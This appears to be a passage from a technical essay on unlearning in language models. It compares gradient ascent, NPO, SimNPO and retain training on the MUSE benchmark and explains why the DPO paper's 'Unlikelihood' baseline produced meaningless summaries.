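The usual way to limit the spread of damage is to keep training on text the model should still handle well, or to penalise drift from the original model's predictions on that text. Zhou and colleagues measured how much the continued training helps on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table gives scores out of 100 for a model's answers to questions about the text to forget and the text to keep. "Zhou's method" is the version that uses both of their losses and sorts the words with DistilBERT.

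| Model | News: forget | News: keep | Books: forget | Books: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| Ascent alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ascent with retain training | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0 | 3.7 |
| NPO with retain training | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO with retain training | 53.0 | 45.8 | 1.6 | 52.7 |
| Zhou's method with retain training | 54.7 | 43.7 | 3.0 | 40.2 |

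Without retain training, NPO, SimNPO and Zhou's method did about as badly as gradient ascent, keeping at most 1.2 points of the knowledge they should have preserved. The forget sets are very large, and neither a bounded loss nor carefully choosing which words to unlearn was enough to protect that knowledge.

Retain training reduced the damage from the bounded losses considerably but not completely, and it did little for ascent. This difference fits the mathematics, since retain training has to oppose an ascent gradient that never fades. On the news articles, the three bounded methods preserved most of the knowledge they should have kept, but they left the model with far more knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget than a retrained model would have. On the books, they removed far more than retraining did, and all three lost knowledge they should have kept.

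In the book experiment, the row for ascent with mismatch and drift penalty shows Yao and colleagues' three-loss method, whose drift penalty used other books. The penalty protected the exam score well, keeping MMLU at 64.0% after five books, compared with 31.0% for ascent alone. But the conversation score fell from 8.03 after the fourth book to 4.94 after the fifth. On Mistral, it fell from 7.24 to 2.84 at the same point, and the exam score was again unaffected.

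One possible reason is that passages from novels don't look like conversations, so penalizing drift on novels may not prevent drift in chat. Yao and colleagues had advised using the same format for the retained text and the text to be unlearned. The random mismatch could also harm conversation, since it trains the model to follow an opening with an unrelated continuation. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. In either case, retained text best protects the kind of writing it contains, so a developer has to decide in advance which abilities it should cover.

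### The meaningless summaries in the DPO paper

The unlikelihood loss can also cause this kind of damage, as it did in Korbak and colleagues' models. But the failure that critics of unlikelihood could most easily cite is probably a failure of gradient ascent.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, introduced DPO and compared it with a baseline called "Unlikelihood" in an experiment on writing positive film reviews. They left this baseline out of their experiments on summarising Reddit posts and on dialogue because it generally produced meaningless responses, which they attributed to lowering likelihood without any constraint.

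As the paper describes it, the baseline raises the log-probability of the accepted response and lowers that of the rejected one. It therefore minimises log p on the rejected response, as gradient ascent does, whereas Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood loss minimises -log(1 - p). Despite the shared name, the baseline's push on a rejected word does not fade as the word becomes improbable, as it does under their loss. DPO's loss contains the same two pushes, multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the accepted response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using such a weight, but weak evidence against the 2019 unlikelihood loss.

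The formula can't be the whole explanation, because He and Glass also lowered log p and did their Ubuntu model little harm. But they used a stopping rule, and the baseline's description includes none. Their malicious replies were also only a few words long, while a summary can run to several sentences, so training on a summary lowers the probability of more words.

The bad examples also differed. In the repetition experiments, a program marked the specific words at fault, which the model had just generated. A rejected summary is usually fluent English that somebody liked slightly less than another summary. If a post is about a girlfriend and a lost ring, both summaries will mention them, so penalising every word of the worse summary lowers the probability of words the better one also needs, along with much of the grammar both rely on.
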